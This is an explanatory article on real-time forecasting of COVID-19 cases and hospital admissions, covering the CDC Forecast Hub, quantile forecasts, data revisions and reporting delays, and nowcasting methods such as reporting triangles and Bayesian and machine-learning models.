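# Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 case counts: weekly updates, data revisions and shifting patterns

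## What a weekly COVID-19 forecast is

A weekly COVID-19 forecast is a prediction, made each week, of how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths health authorities will report in a place over the next few weeks. Universities, companies, public agencies and some private individuals began producing these forecasts in March 2020. In April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public-health agency, set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. More than 90 teams contributed forecasts to the Hub, which stored them in one format with a time stamp and combined them each week into a single forecast, called the ensemble. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

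### From infection to case count

A case forecast predicts how many cases will be reported, and an infection can go unreported at any of several steps. An infected person may or may not fall ill some days later, and only some of those who fall ill get tested. If a laboratory finds the virus, it passes the result to a health department, which adds the case to its running total. In the years when the Hub forecast cases, a center at Johns Hopkins University collected these totals from state and local departments, and the Hub judged forecasts against the Johns Hopkins figures. The case count for a week, which runs from Sunday to Saturday, is Saturday's running total minus the previous Saturday's.

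People drop out all along this chain, so the case count is smaller than the number of people infected, and it lags behind the infections. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* and point out that teams worked with the date of the report, not the dates of infection, illness or test. Someone who caught the virus on the first of the month, fell ill on the fifth and took a test on the eighth might enter the count on the tenth, or much later if the laboratory had a backlog. One week's count therefore mixes infections from several earlier weeks, and health departments keep correcting it after publication.

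The ratio of reported cases to infections also varies. The definition of a reported case differed between states and changed over time, as Lopez and colleagues note, and so did the amount of testing. US laboratories ran about 17.4 million molecular tests a week at the peak in January 2022 and fewer than a million by late April 2023 (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023, *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration*). Forecasters therefore have to predict both the epidemic and the testing system, usually with no separate information about how the testing system will change.

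Case counts are awkward to forecast, but forecasters took them on because cases are usually reported sooner after infection than deaths are. A reliable case forecast would therefore give hospitals and governments more time to act than a reliable death forecast.

### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenario projections

A weekly COVID-19 forecast predicts the case count that health departments will report for the current week or a later one. It is unconditional, so the forecaster commits to the prediction whatever governments, the virus and the public do in the meantime. A scenario projection is conditional. It estimates what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a new variant spreading 50% faster than the old one, and it often extends months ahead. Anyone can check a forecast against the reported count once the week is over, but there is no such count for a projection whose assumptions never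 came true.

The distinction is less clear in practice. CDC's *COVID-19 forecasts* (2021), a national case chart from February of that year, warned that the models made various assumptions about social distancing, which might not match recent changes in behavior. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period. The others were in effect conditional on behavior staying the same, though the Hub collected them all as forecasts and evaluators scored them as such.

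A nowcast estimates the final figure for a week that is over, or nearly over, but whose reports are not all in. When later revisions are large, a forecast needs a nowcast as its starting point. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a German system in which every indicator was subject to revision, so the teams combined their forecasting models with a nowcasting step.

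### How teams write a forecast down

A single number would hide how sure the forecaster is, so the Hub asked for quantiles. The quantile at level 0.9 is the value that, in the model's reckoning, the eventual count has a 90% chance of not exceeding. In symbols, with *Y* for the eventual count and *q*(τ) for the quantile at level τ, the forecast states that P(*Y* ≤ *q*(τ)) = τ. For cases, teams could give seven quantiles. Here is an invented forecast for next week in a state that reported 10,000 cases last week:

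| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,200 | 11,500 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

The value at level 0.5 is the median. Under the forecast, the count is equally likely to fall above or below 11,500. Pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals. The outermost pair gives the 95% interval, 8,000 to 18,000, with a 2.5% chance of a count below it and a 2.5% chance of one above. The next pair gives an 80% interval of 9,000 to 15,000, and the inner pair gives a 50% interval of 10,200 to 13,000.

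If the count exceeds 18,000, the table does not indicate by how much. It also has only seven levels, whereas the Hub allowed 23 for deaths and admissions. Cramer and colleagues explain that the Hub used fewer levels for cases to keep the volume of data manageable, because it took case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties as well as for states and the nation.

The horizon is the number of weeks ahead. Teams could submit case forecasts for horizons of up to eight weeks, while the Hub's ensemble covered at most four. The Hub also built a baseline forecast for comparison, which repeats the latest count and bases its uncertainty on past week-to-week changes. In the invented state, its median would be 10,000 at every horizon. The baseline never predicts a rise or a fall, so a team that cannot beat it either has learned nothing useful about where the epidemic is going or is far too confident in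 its forecasts.

Forecasters often think more about growth than about counts. The growth factor is this week's count divided by last week's. The median in the table implies a growth factor of 11,500 / 10,000 = 1.15. If that growth factor held for four weeks, the state would report 10,000 × 1.15⁴, or about 17,500 cases, in the fourth week. With a growth factor of 1.3, it would report about 28,600. Small errors in growth compound into large errors in counts, which is the basic reason a four-week forecast is so much harder than a one-week forecast.

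The reproduction number, written *R* or *R*t, describes the same trend in terms of infections. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects at a given time, so the epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Converting a weekly growth factor to *R* requires an assumption about the time between one infection and the next. If that time were always exactly five days, *R* would equal the growth factor raised to the power 5/7, and growth factors of 1.15 and 1.3 would correspond to reproduction numbers of roughly 1.1 and 1.2. The conversion holds only while testing stays steady, because doubling a county's testing may sharply raise its growth factor even if each infected person infects no more people than before. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), published separately from the agency's forecasts, gives estimates of the current trend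 for the nation, the states and smaller areas built around shared hospital care.

### One week in February 2021

The count for the first week of February 2021 closed on Saturday the 6th. Teams had until Monday the 8th to submit forecasts for that week's ensemble. Each team uploaded a single file to a public repository, where automatic checks tested its dates, quantile levels and format. The Hub did not reject forecasts because their numbers looked implausible. It did require them to be on time, since the time stamp proves that a team made its forecast before the outcome was known.

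On Monday evening or Tuesday morning, the Hub's staff combined the files into the ensemble. CDC staff then reviewed the result, and the agency usually posted it on Wednesday. COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021), a weekly report from the end of that year, describes this routine. The project's website, COVID-19 Forecast Hub, gives Thursday as the posting day, so the day may have changed over the years. The ensemble in this case combined forecasts from 27 modeling groups, and CDC posted it on Wednesday, 10 February. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) predicted that new cases would likely decrease over the next four weeks, with 355,000 to 869,000 in the week ending 6 March.

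The Hub counted the week already under way as the first week ahead. For a team that submitted on Monday 8 February, "one week ahead" meant the week ending Saturday 13 February, which was in its second day. "Four weeks ahead" meant the week ending 6 March, less than four weeks after the deadline.

The width of the interval is as informative as its middle. In February the upper end was about two and a half times the lower. Five months later, in a report dated 13 July, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021) combined 40 models and forecast 54,256 to 382,752 cases for the week ending 7 August, again about four weeks out. The upper end was about seven times the lower. A planner could read that as a range from a quiet week to a serious wave, while the Delta variant was spreading. Even a one-week forecast could have a wide interval. For the week ending 1 January 2022, early in the Omicron wave, the ensemble's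 95% interval ran from 1,064,269 to 2,026,063 cases.

### From cases to admissions and emergency visits

The Hub began in April 2020 with forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations. For the first month, its staff downloaded the forecasts teams had put online and converted them to the common format. From May, the teams had to do this themselves. The Hub added case forecasts in July, and CDC first posted an ensemble forecast of cases on 6 August.

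In September 2021 the Hub cut its main case ensemble to a one-week horizon because forecasts at longer horizons had proved unreliable, and in December 2021 CDC stopped posting case forecasts. The December date comes from the papers by Cramer and colleagues and Lopez and colleagues, both with CDC co-authors; an archived CDC page, *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023), gives February 2022 instead. The Hub kept computing case ensembles until 20 February 2023.

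By then, sources of case counts were shutting down. Johns Hopkins closed its data center on 10 March 2023, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Johns Hopkins shuts down COVID-19 data tracking hub after 3 years* (2023). CDC stopped reporting national weekly case totals when the federal public health emergency expired on 11 May. Silk and colleagues explain that the totals tracked the spread of the virus less and less well because laboratories tested less, people tested more at home, reporting practices had changed, and many infections caused no symptoms. Infections stayed notifiable and records of individual cases remained available, but there was no longer a national weekly total like those the Hub had forecast.

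Hospital admissions later became the main indicator. CDC's *Behind the Model*, an explainer on the current forecasts, gives three practical reasons: hospitals report admissions widely, admissions are common enough to forecast while deaths are often too rare, and a hospital that expects a surge can add staff or delay elective surgery. Admissions give somewhat less warning than case counts, because infected people are admitted to a hospital later than they are tested.

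The original Hub stopped taking submissions in May 2024, at the start of a pause in mandatory hospital reporting that lasted until November. CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates its successor. In June 2025 the new Hub began accepting forecasts of a second measure, the percentage of emergency department visits that end with a COVID-19 diagnosis, and in February 2026 it added these forecasts to its public page. Some patients visit an emergency department before they are admitted, and CDC expects trends in these visits to appear one to two weeks before trends in admissions. The new target thus restores some of the early warning that case counts were supposed to give.

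The weekly schedule has also changed. According to the repository for CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, preliminary hospital data arrive on Wednesday, teams submit by 11 p.m. that day, and the official data follow on Friday. Teams may submit predictions for the week just ended, the current week and the next three weeks. The current week is now horizon 0, whereas the old Hub labeled the week of its Monday deadline "one week ahead". Comparisons of "one week" accuracy across the two periods need to account for this difference in labeling.

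### Reading a forecast from October 2026

CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*, in the version of 16 October 2026, predicts that US hospitals will report about 3,600 new admissions of patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 for the week ending 24 October. The forecasters put the chance that the number falls between 2,500 and 5,800 at 95%. The prediction combines 13 forecasts from 12 modeling groups. Under the Hub's rules, the groups had to submit by Wednesday, 14 October, ten days before the end of the forecast week.

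CDC adds that the median suggests a decrease from 3,800 admissions in the week ending 10 October. A fall from 3,800 to 3,600 is only about 5% over two weeks, and the interval stretches from a fall of a third to a rise of a half, so the forecast is also consistent with an increase.

The comparison figure is also uncertain, because more reports for that week may still come in. CDC therefore calls it the 3,800 admissions "so far reported". On the same page, CDC notes that fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week in 31 states and in the United States as a whole. If late reports raised the 10 October figure to 4,000, a median of 3,600 would be a fall of 10% instead of 5%, and any model that had used 3,800 without adjusting it would have started too low.

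The forecast for emergency departments on the same page is that COVID-19 will account for 0.4% of visits in the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 0.25% to 0.66%, compared with 0.44% two weeks earlier. Only three groups contributed to this forecast. CDC does not qualify this figure with "so far". Participation is voluntary, but many facilities report automatically, which keeps the data fairly stable. The percentage can fall because fewer people come in with COVID-19 or because more people come in with something else, such as influenza.

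The forecasts on that page run to 31 October. On 1 December, *Hospitalizations rising for flu, COVID and RSV* (Twenter, 2026) reported from CDC data that hospitalizations for all three diseases were climbing, earlier than usual for the season. This neither confirms nor refutes the slight October decline, because the forecasts do not cover December.

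## How reported counts are revised

On 21 July 2020, the New York City health department's public file showed 9 COVID-19 cases among people tested that day. The next day's file showed 65 for the same date, and the file of 23 July showed 132. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* (Harris, 2022) takes these figures from successive daily versions of the file. The count rose because results were still coming in. The 3,800 hospital admissions "so far reported" in CDC's forecast of October 2026 are provisional in the same way.

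### Why the figure for a week changes

Most revisions come from late reports. Harris estimated that between mid-August and late September 2020, 4.1% of New York's cases reached the public file on the day of the test and 87% within five days. Delays had lengthened from March to June and then shortened, so a correction based on spring delays would have been misleading in the autumn.

Hospitals report late too. If a US hospital reports on the Thursday after the week ends, the preliminary figures that forecasters used the night before don't include its patients. Those patients first appear in the final version, which includes reports received by that Friday or Saturday, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, a documentation page from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University.

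Health departments usually close over holidays, which delays reports until they reopen. Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, found clear dips in US confirmed cases around Thanksgiving and New Year. Weekends have a similar but smaller effect. Weekly totals remove most of the weekend effect because every Sunday-to-Saturday count includes one Saturday and one Sunday. Holidays affect weekly totals more because they can shift cases from one week's count to the next, which looks like a fall followed by a surge.

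Sometimes a reporting problem delays cases for longer, and the department then releases them in one batch. On 16 July 2020, for example, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases delayed over the previous two weeks.

Revisions can also lower a count. If someone tests positive at a clinic and again in hospital, the health department may receive two records and count two cases until staff match them. Audits also find misclassified cases and deaths. Washington State admitted errors in its early death counts and lowered them. Its counties had the four largest downward revisions in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020).

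A new case definition can change the count abruptly. China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria in the first months of the epidemic. *Using Reports of Own and Others' Symptoms and Diagnosis on Social Media* (2020) describes a temporary surge in new cases when Hubei province began to apply the fifth edition on 12 February 2020. The surge resulted from the new criteria rather than faster spread of the virus.

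Other revisions only move cases between dates. When a health department cleared a backlog, the Johns Hopkins team that compiled the US case counts tried to work out with local authorities which days the cases belonged to, and spread them over those days (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021, *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*). The total stays the same, but the count falls for the week when the backlog was reported and rises for earlier weeks.

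### Date of the test or date of the report

A health department can list a case under the day the person fell ill, the day of the test or the day the report arrived. New York's file used the day of the test. Counts by test date fall at the newest end of the series, even when the epidemic is growing, because many reports for those days have not yet arrived. On 26 September 2020, as a new wave was building, the file showed 456 cases for 21 September, after five days of reporting, and only 11 for the 26th, after less than one. By 7 November the figure for 21 September had risen to 513.

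Recent case counts stay incomplete for longer when cases are dated by symptom onset, because people fall ill before they are tested. Italy's national health institute left out the last 14 days when it estimated the reproduction number from such a series. *A study on the possible merits of using symptomatic cases* (2021) compares the Italian series of 16 December 2020 with the version of 1 March 2021. Counts for the last 14 days of the December series had changed greatly, and earlier counts had changed by up to 10%. Leaving out the last 14 days therefore avoided the largest revisions but not all of them, and it also removed the most recent evidence about the epidemic's direction.

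A series of case counts by report date is complete at the end of each day, and later changes only correct errors. But each day's count mixes people tested on many days, so a change in the epidemic's direction appears late and looks more gradual than it was. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state the delays and revisions in their data, because counts by report date and by test date can both mislead.

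Counts by report date also jump when delayed cases are added all at once. According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), a technical fault kept 15,841 cases out of the UK's daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020. More than three quarters of them belonged to the last three days of that period. Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* cites a Press Association report that an Excel file of laboratory results had reached its maximum size. The agency added all the missing cases to the totals for the following weekend, which came to 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday, as ZME Science reported. About 44% of the cases announced that weekend were therefore delayed ones. As a result, the daily totals understated growth in late September and greatly overstated it in early October.

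The US Forecast Hub's case series counted cases by the date they were reported, so its forecasters had to deal with such jumps. Lopez and colleagues found at least one day with a reported number outside the expected range in 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place. That is only 2.5%, but a jump in the latest week can distort a forecast that starts from that week.

### A notation for data versions

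Identifying a count requires both the week it describes and the date it was looked up. Let *Y*(*t*, *s*) be the count for week *t* as it stood on date *s*. The data version of date *s* is the set of values *Y*(*t*, *s*) for all weeks up to *s*. A revision between date *s* and a later date *s*′ is the difference *Y*(*t*, *s*′) − *Y*(*t*, *s*). The final count is *Y*(*t*, ∞), although in practice analysts pick a date by which they expect the figures to have settled. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (Guan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent notation, with the reporting date as a superscript. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* instead uses the number of weeks since the first report as the second index, so 0 marks the first figure and ∞ the final one.

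Suppose that 10,000 people test positive every week. The department has 80% of the reports by the end of the week, 95% a week later and all of them after two weeks. Its series by test date would then develop like this:

| Week of test | Known at end of week 1 | Known at end of week 2 | Known at end of week 3 | Known at end of week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | – | 8,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
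| 3 | – | – | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 8,000 |

Each column is a data version, and each row is the history of one week's count. The last column appears to show a declining epidemic, with a growth factor of 8,000 / 9,500 = 0.84, although weekly cases are constant. If cases were growing by 15% a week, the same delays would give a growth factor of 1.15 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.97, and the epidemic would appear to be shrinking slightly. Comparing first reports, along the diagonal, gives the right growth factor, but only while the delays stay the same. The next section describes better corrections.

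The table also gives the series by report date. The third version totals 27,500 cases and the fourth 37,500, so 10,000 reports arrived in week 4. The level is right, but 2,000 of those reports are for tests from weeks 2 and 3. If the department had also deleted 12,000 duplicates that week, the count by report date would have been −2,000. Such negative counts do occur. *Measuring the Change in European and US COVID-19 Death Rates* (2020) notes falls in cumulative deaths in the Johns Hopkins data and attributes them to corrections that the compilers could not assign to earlier dates. By then the compilers had recorded 22 changes to past data for European countries and 19 for US jurisdictions.

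### How an archive keeps old versions

Many agencies overwrite yesterday's file with today's, so someone else has to save the old one. Cramer and colleagues explain that the Forecast Hub stored the Johns Hopkins, USAFacts and New York Times counts in its public repository, whose change history preserves dated versions. A researcher can look up the file as it stood on a given Monday to see what forecasters knew that day.

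The Delphi group built a database for this purpose, which has been public since April 2020. At the time of Reinhart and colleagues' paper, it held more than 170 series from 12 sources, including case counts, insurance claims, surveys and web searches. Every value has two dates. CMU Delphi's *Date Coding and Revisions* gives the example of a test result recorded by a provider on 1 October that took several days to reach the database. The "time value" (*t* in the notation above) is 1 October, and the "issue" (*s*) is the day Delphi made the figure available. Delphi stores each revision in a new row with a new issue date and keeps the old row.

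By default, the database returns the newest value for each date. CMU Delphi's *COVIDcast Epidata API* lists three other kinds of query. A query "as of" 28 September 2020 returns the latest value that Delphi had issued by that day for each earlier date, which is one column of the table. A query by issue returns everything published on the chosen days. A query by lag returns values of the same age, such as all those issued seven days after the event, which lie along one diagonal of the table. Delphi is moving its sources one by one to a new interface, and its migration guide gives a function for retrieving a snapshot for a chosen date from that interface.

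Forecasters use these queries to train models on data as incomplete as the data they will forecast from, and to test the models without using information that became available only later. However, an archive contains only the versions that someone saved. Google began publishing its COVID-19 search data in early September 2020, so McDonald and colleagues had no versions from that summer and used the finished series instead. They considered this acceptable because they saw no reason for Google to revise the data.

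### How large the revisions are

A large revision does limited harm if forecasters can predict it. Reinhart and colleagues examined US data on insurance claims from doctors' offices, where revisions were large but regular enough to model statistically, perhaps with a separate model for each place. The median error of the first figure was over 10%, and estimates typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. Because the series gives a percentage of visits, early figures can err in either direction. They were too high in Arizona in June 2020 and too low in New York in June and July.

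Revisions to case counts were much harder to predict. McDonald and colleagues give the example of the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, where reported case rates had a spike near the end of the series. The rates went unrevised from 28 September 2020 until 19 October, when a major correction removed the spike and changed all the earlier figures. Across the states, Reinhart and colleagues found large revisions to cases and deaths even 30 to 60 days after the first report. Much of the revision came from a few states and dates on which an audit or a cleared backlog added or removed thousands of cases or deaths at once.

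Revisions to US county death counts were smaller early in the pandemic. Of 2,100 revisions reported in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts*, 582 changed the count by more than two deaths, and 354 of those were increases.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, studied revisions to the counts of hospital admissions that US agencies now forecast. They looked at the newest figure available to forecasters for each of 1,430 combinations of state and week in the 2024–25 season. The figure later changed by at most 1% in 20% of them and by more than 25% in 18%. The largest revision was 603 admissions, and the holiday season was especially prone to revision. Scaling every state's figure up by the average revision would therefore make many accurate figures worse and still leave the most heavily revised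 ones much too low.

Percentages can exaggerate a revision when the numbers are small. *Flusion* (2024), which describes an influenza forecasting model, reports that Washington State first gave a count of 43 influenza admissions for 7 October 2023 and later cut it to 4. The drop of 39 is about 91% of the first count but 975% of the final one. Most revisions to the influenza data were small.

### New Zealand's winter of 2025

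New Zealand had no model-based forecasting program for seasonal respiratory disease before 2025. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) describe the program's first season and compare their reports from that season with the complete data available later. They sent 15 reports to the Ministry of Health and Health New Zealand between 6 June and 3 October.

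Each report used a new set of patient records. These records provided daily counts of COVID-19 cases and hospital admissions across New Zealand, and of admissions with influenza or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) at four hospitals in the Auckland area. One model fitted a smooth curve to the daily counts and estimated how fast they were growing or shrinking. A second model, which another team had built, forecast the next 28 days from an estimated reproduction number and the delays between infection, report and admission.

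Case counts for the newest week regularly rose in the following week's data, so the trend estimates tended to be too low. To isolate this effect, Plank and colleagues refitted the trend model to the final data, cut off at the same dates as the original fits, so that any difference between the two fits came from revisions. In late July, when revisions were substantial, the real-time estimates were lower than the refitted ones. At the winter peak, the model's expected count was only about 28 cases a day, so three late records would lower a day's initial count by more than a tenth.

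The estimates were furthest off in Reports 5 to 7. Report 6, dated 1 August, used case data up to 27 July. It estimated that cases were shrinking by about 3% a day, which would halve them in 23 days, and put the reproduction number at 0.89. It gave only a 3% chance that cases were growing. The complete data show that cases fell for about two weeks after a peak around the start of July and then held steady until mid-August. The estimate was therefore too optimistic, though the report mentioned stable activity as a possibility, and over the season the 95% intervals of the real-time and final estimates overlapped. Data revisions contributed to the error, as did a brief rise in the growth rate in those weeks, because the model smooths out sudden changes in growth.

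Estimates of COVID-19 admissions erred in the opposite direction and were too high in most reports. The authorities added late admissions but also removed patients whom they later judged to have been in hospital for something else. The quick data source included probable COVID-19 admissions, while the more reliable clinical coding could arrive as late as 21 days after the month of discharge. Report 6 left out the last five days of admissions because they were incomplete, but this could not correct for patients whom the authorities would reclassify weeks later. The authorities revised the counts for some days several times, including days from the first data set of the season.

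Counts of influenza and RSV admissions changed far less, and the count for any given date changed at most once, so the real-time estimates for both were closer to the final ones. The real-time estimates were least accurate near the peaks, where they suggested that admissions were still rising.

Although the starting data were later revised, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained 99.5% of the later daily case counts and 97.7% of the daily admissions over 20 weekly starting dates. Those shares are above 95% because the intervals were wider than necessary, which also left room for errors in the starting data. Early in the season, the forecasts were slow to pick up the rise in cases and were mostly too low. Admission forecasts had larger relative errors than case forecasts, with spikes at 3, 10, 17 and 24 days ahead. Plank and colleagues suggest that the spikes may have occurred because the model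 missed part of a weekday pattern, or because the authorities mostly revised the data on the same day each week.

The team did not correct for revisions during the season because it could not tell how large they would be. For earlier years, it had only a single finished data set that did not show when each case or admission was added. The 15 updates from 2025 provide this information, and Plank and colleagues propose using it to estimate how likely each possible final count is, given a reported count and its age.

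## Estimating the newest counts before all reports are in

Forecasters can estimate how many reports are still missing if they have a record of how earlier counts grew after their first release. The New Zealand team lacked such a record in 2025. To make a nowcast, forecasters divide a week's partial count by the share of cases usually reported by that stage. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) note in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* that insurers need such an estimate to decide how much money to set aside for claims.

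### The reporting triangle

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each week and a column for each delay. Let *X*(*t*, *d*) be the number of cases from week *t* that enter the record *d* weeks after that week's first release, so that *d* = 0 for the first release itself. The count known on a given date, *Y*(*t*, *s*) in the notation for data versions, is the sum of all the *X*(*t*, *d*) released by then. Here is an invented example, as it stands just after the first release for week 5:

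| Week of test | First release (*d* = 0) | Added a week later (*d* = 1) | Added two weeks later (*d* = 2) | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 1,200 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 1,400 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 5,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 6,300 | 1,800 | – | 8,100 |
| 5 | 7,000 | – | – | 7,000 |

The dashes stand for reports that have not arrived. They fill a triangle in the lower right corner, and statisticians call the whole table a reporting triangle.

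Weeks 1 to 3 are complete, so they show how quickly reports come in. Of their 21,000 cases, 14,700 came with the first release and another 4,200 a week later. The first release therefore contains 70% of cases, the first two contain 90%, and the third completes the count. Dividing week 4's 8,100 cases by 0.9 gives 9,000, and dividing week 5's 7,000 by 0.7 gives 10,000. The estimated counts therefore rise from 8,000 in week 3 to 10,000 in week 5, even though the reported count fell in the latest week.

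Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) use a version of this method in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, a study of German hospital admissions with severe acute respiratory infections (SARI). They fill the empty cells one column at a time. In the invented table, the second release increased the first-release total for weeks 1 to 4 by 2/7, from 21,000 cases to 27,000, so week 5 should gain 7,000 × 2/7 = 2,000. The third release added 1/9 to the cases known by then, which adds 900 cases for week 4 and 1,000 for week 5. The totals are again 9,000 and 10,000. With real data the two calculations differ slightly, because this one also uses what is known about week 4.

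The forecaster has to choose how many past weeks to learn from. A long window averages out chance variation, while a short one adapts sooner when reporting speeds up or slows down. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle use 15 weeks.

They also use past errors to estimate the nowcast's uncertainty. For each of a series of earlier weeks, they calculate the nowcast they would have made with the data version available then and compare it with the reports that came in later. The typical size of these errors determines the spread of a probability distribution for the missing cases, here centered on 3,000. Adding the 7,000 known cases gives a distribution for the total. If past errors suggested a 95% interval of 2,000 to 4,000 missing cases, the interval for the week 5 total would be 9,000 to 11,000. The whole procedure needs about 30 weeks of saved data versions, half for the multiplication factors and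 half for the errors.

The distribution allows only additions, so the nowcast can never be lower than the count already reported. It therefore cannot account for later reductions, such as a health department deleting duplicates the following week.

### From a small error to a large one

A simple forecast repeats the latest weekly growth factor. In the reported series, that factor is 7,000 / 8,100, or about 0.86, and the forecast falls to about 3,900 cases after four more weeks. In the corrected series, the factor is 10,000 / 9,000, or about 1.11, and the forecast rises to about 15,200. A hospital that used the reported series would prepare for only about a quarter of the cases forecast from the corrected series.

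Suppose a holiday falls in the latest week and only 60% of its cases make the first release. The true count is still 10,000, but the department reports 6,000. A forecaster who divides by the usual 70% gets about 8,600, which is 14% too low. An error that large can make growing cases appear to fall. The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake of dividing by 60% after reporting has returned to normal.

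| Latest week | Count used | Growth factor | Forecast four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting, no correction | 7,000 | 0.86 | 3,900 |
| Normal reporting, divided by 70% | 10,000 | 1.11 | 15,200 |
| Holiday, no correction | 6,000 | 0.74 | 1,800 |
| Holiday, divided by 70% | 8,600 | 0.95 | 7,100 |
| Normal reporting, divided by 60% | 11,700 | 1.30 | 32,900 |

A nowcast that is 14% too low has made the four-week forecast 54% too low. The forecast multiplies the latest count by the growth factor four times, and the growth factor is itself proportional to the latest count, so the error enters five times. If the nowcast is *k* times the true count, a forecast *h* weeks ahead is *k*<sup>*h*+1</sup> times what it would have been, and here (6/7)⁵ is about 0.46. Models that average growth over several weeks magnify errors less but take longer to respond to a real change.

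Even the holiday forecast of 7,100 is closer to 15,200 than the uncorrected 1,800 is. An imperfect correction can still be worth making.

A forecaster cannot tell from the first count alone what share of cases has been reported. A first release of 7,000 is equally consistent with 10,000 cases at 70% reported and about 11,700 cases at 60% reported. Choosing between them requires other information, such as the dates of public holidays, the counts for neighboring weeks or a second series with shorter delays. More elaborate nowcasting models differ mainly in which of these they use.

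### Estimating the curve and the delays together

The triangle method corrects each week separately. A joint model also assumes that the epidemic usually changes gradually from week to week. In a common form, the expected number of cases from week *t* that are reported with delay *d* is λ(*t*) × *p*(*t*, *d*), where λ(*t*) is the expected total for the week and *p*(*t*, *d*) is the share reported with that delay. The logarithm of λ follows a random walk, so each week's value is the previous week's plus a random change that is usually small.

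A Bayesian model of this kind starts with a range of plausible curves and delays and gives more weight to combinations that fit the reports. This produces a probability distribution for the total, which provides both the nowcast and its prediction intervals. If the first release is surprisingly low, the estimate stays closer to the previous week's level than simple division would put it. This effect is strong while few reports are in and weakens as more arrive. It makes the estimate less sensitive to chance variation but slower to respond to a real jump.

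Wilsens and colleagues cite Höhle and an der Heiden, who in 2014 modeled the occurrence of infections together with the delays in reporting them. They applied the model to a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups used models in which the delays could vary over time. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared eight nowcasting models in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*. The Epiforecasts model described the delays by a curve that was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and could shift in position and width. Another, from a group labeled SU, estimated, for each delay, the chance that a report still missing would arrive then. In the invented example, that chance is 70% at the first release, 67% at the second (20 of the remaining 30) and 100% at the third. The SU model adjusted these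 chances for the day of the week. A third model, from the Dutch public-health institute RIVM, fitted a smooth surface over dates and delays and extended it into the empty corner of the triangle.

The more freely a model lets the reporting shares vary, the harder it is to tell slower reporting from fewer cases. This matters more when delays are long relative to the pace of the epidemic. Reports of COVID-19 hospital deaths in England were usually only a few days late, but *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* points out that even this was a serious difficulty when the epidemic was changing fast. For severe respiratory illness in Brazil, the delay can be weeks, because it includes the time from first symptoms to hospital, the completion of a form and its entry into an electronic system.

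Wilsens and colleagues use machine learning to estimate both the number of cases and the delays. Their expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between filling each empty cell with the number the current models predict and refitting the models to the completed table. Suppose that the shares stay fixed at 70%, 20% and 10%, and that the first guess for week 5 is 9,000. The algorithm fills the two empty cells with 1,800 and 900, which brings the total to 9,700. Repeating the process gives 9,910, then 9,973, and the total approaches 10,000. In a full application, the shares also change in each round, and both models can use many characteristics of the place and date.

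Conventional regression models require the forecaster to specify in advance how each characteristic affects cases and delays. Neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, can learn these effects from the data. In simulations with nonlinear effects, the machine-learning versions beat the regression version, and XGBoost also did best on Argentine COVID-19 cases. But the machine-learning versions are harder to train. Each round of fitting is sure to improve the regression version's fit, whereas a neural network can oscillate or get stuck on a poor solution.

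Guan and colleagues took a more direct approach, training a neural network linked to an epidemic model on pairs of provisional and final series. Compared with an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences, the method's typical nowcast error with additional sensitive data was at least 20% lower in Bogotá and 81% lower in the United States. This does not show that the method would beat simply dividing the provisional counts by a reporting share, and a much simpler model did surprisingly well in the German comparison.

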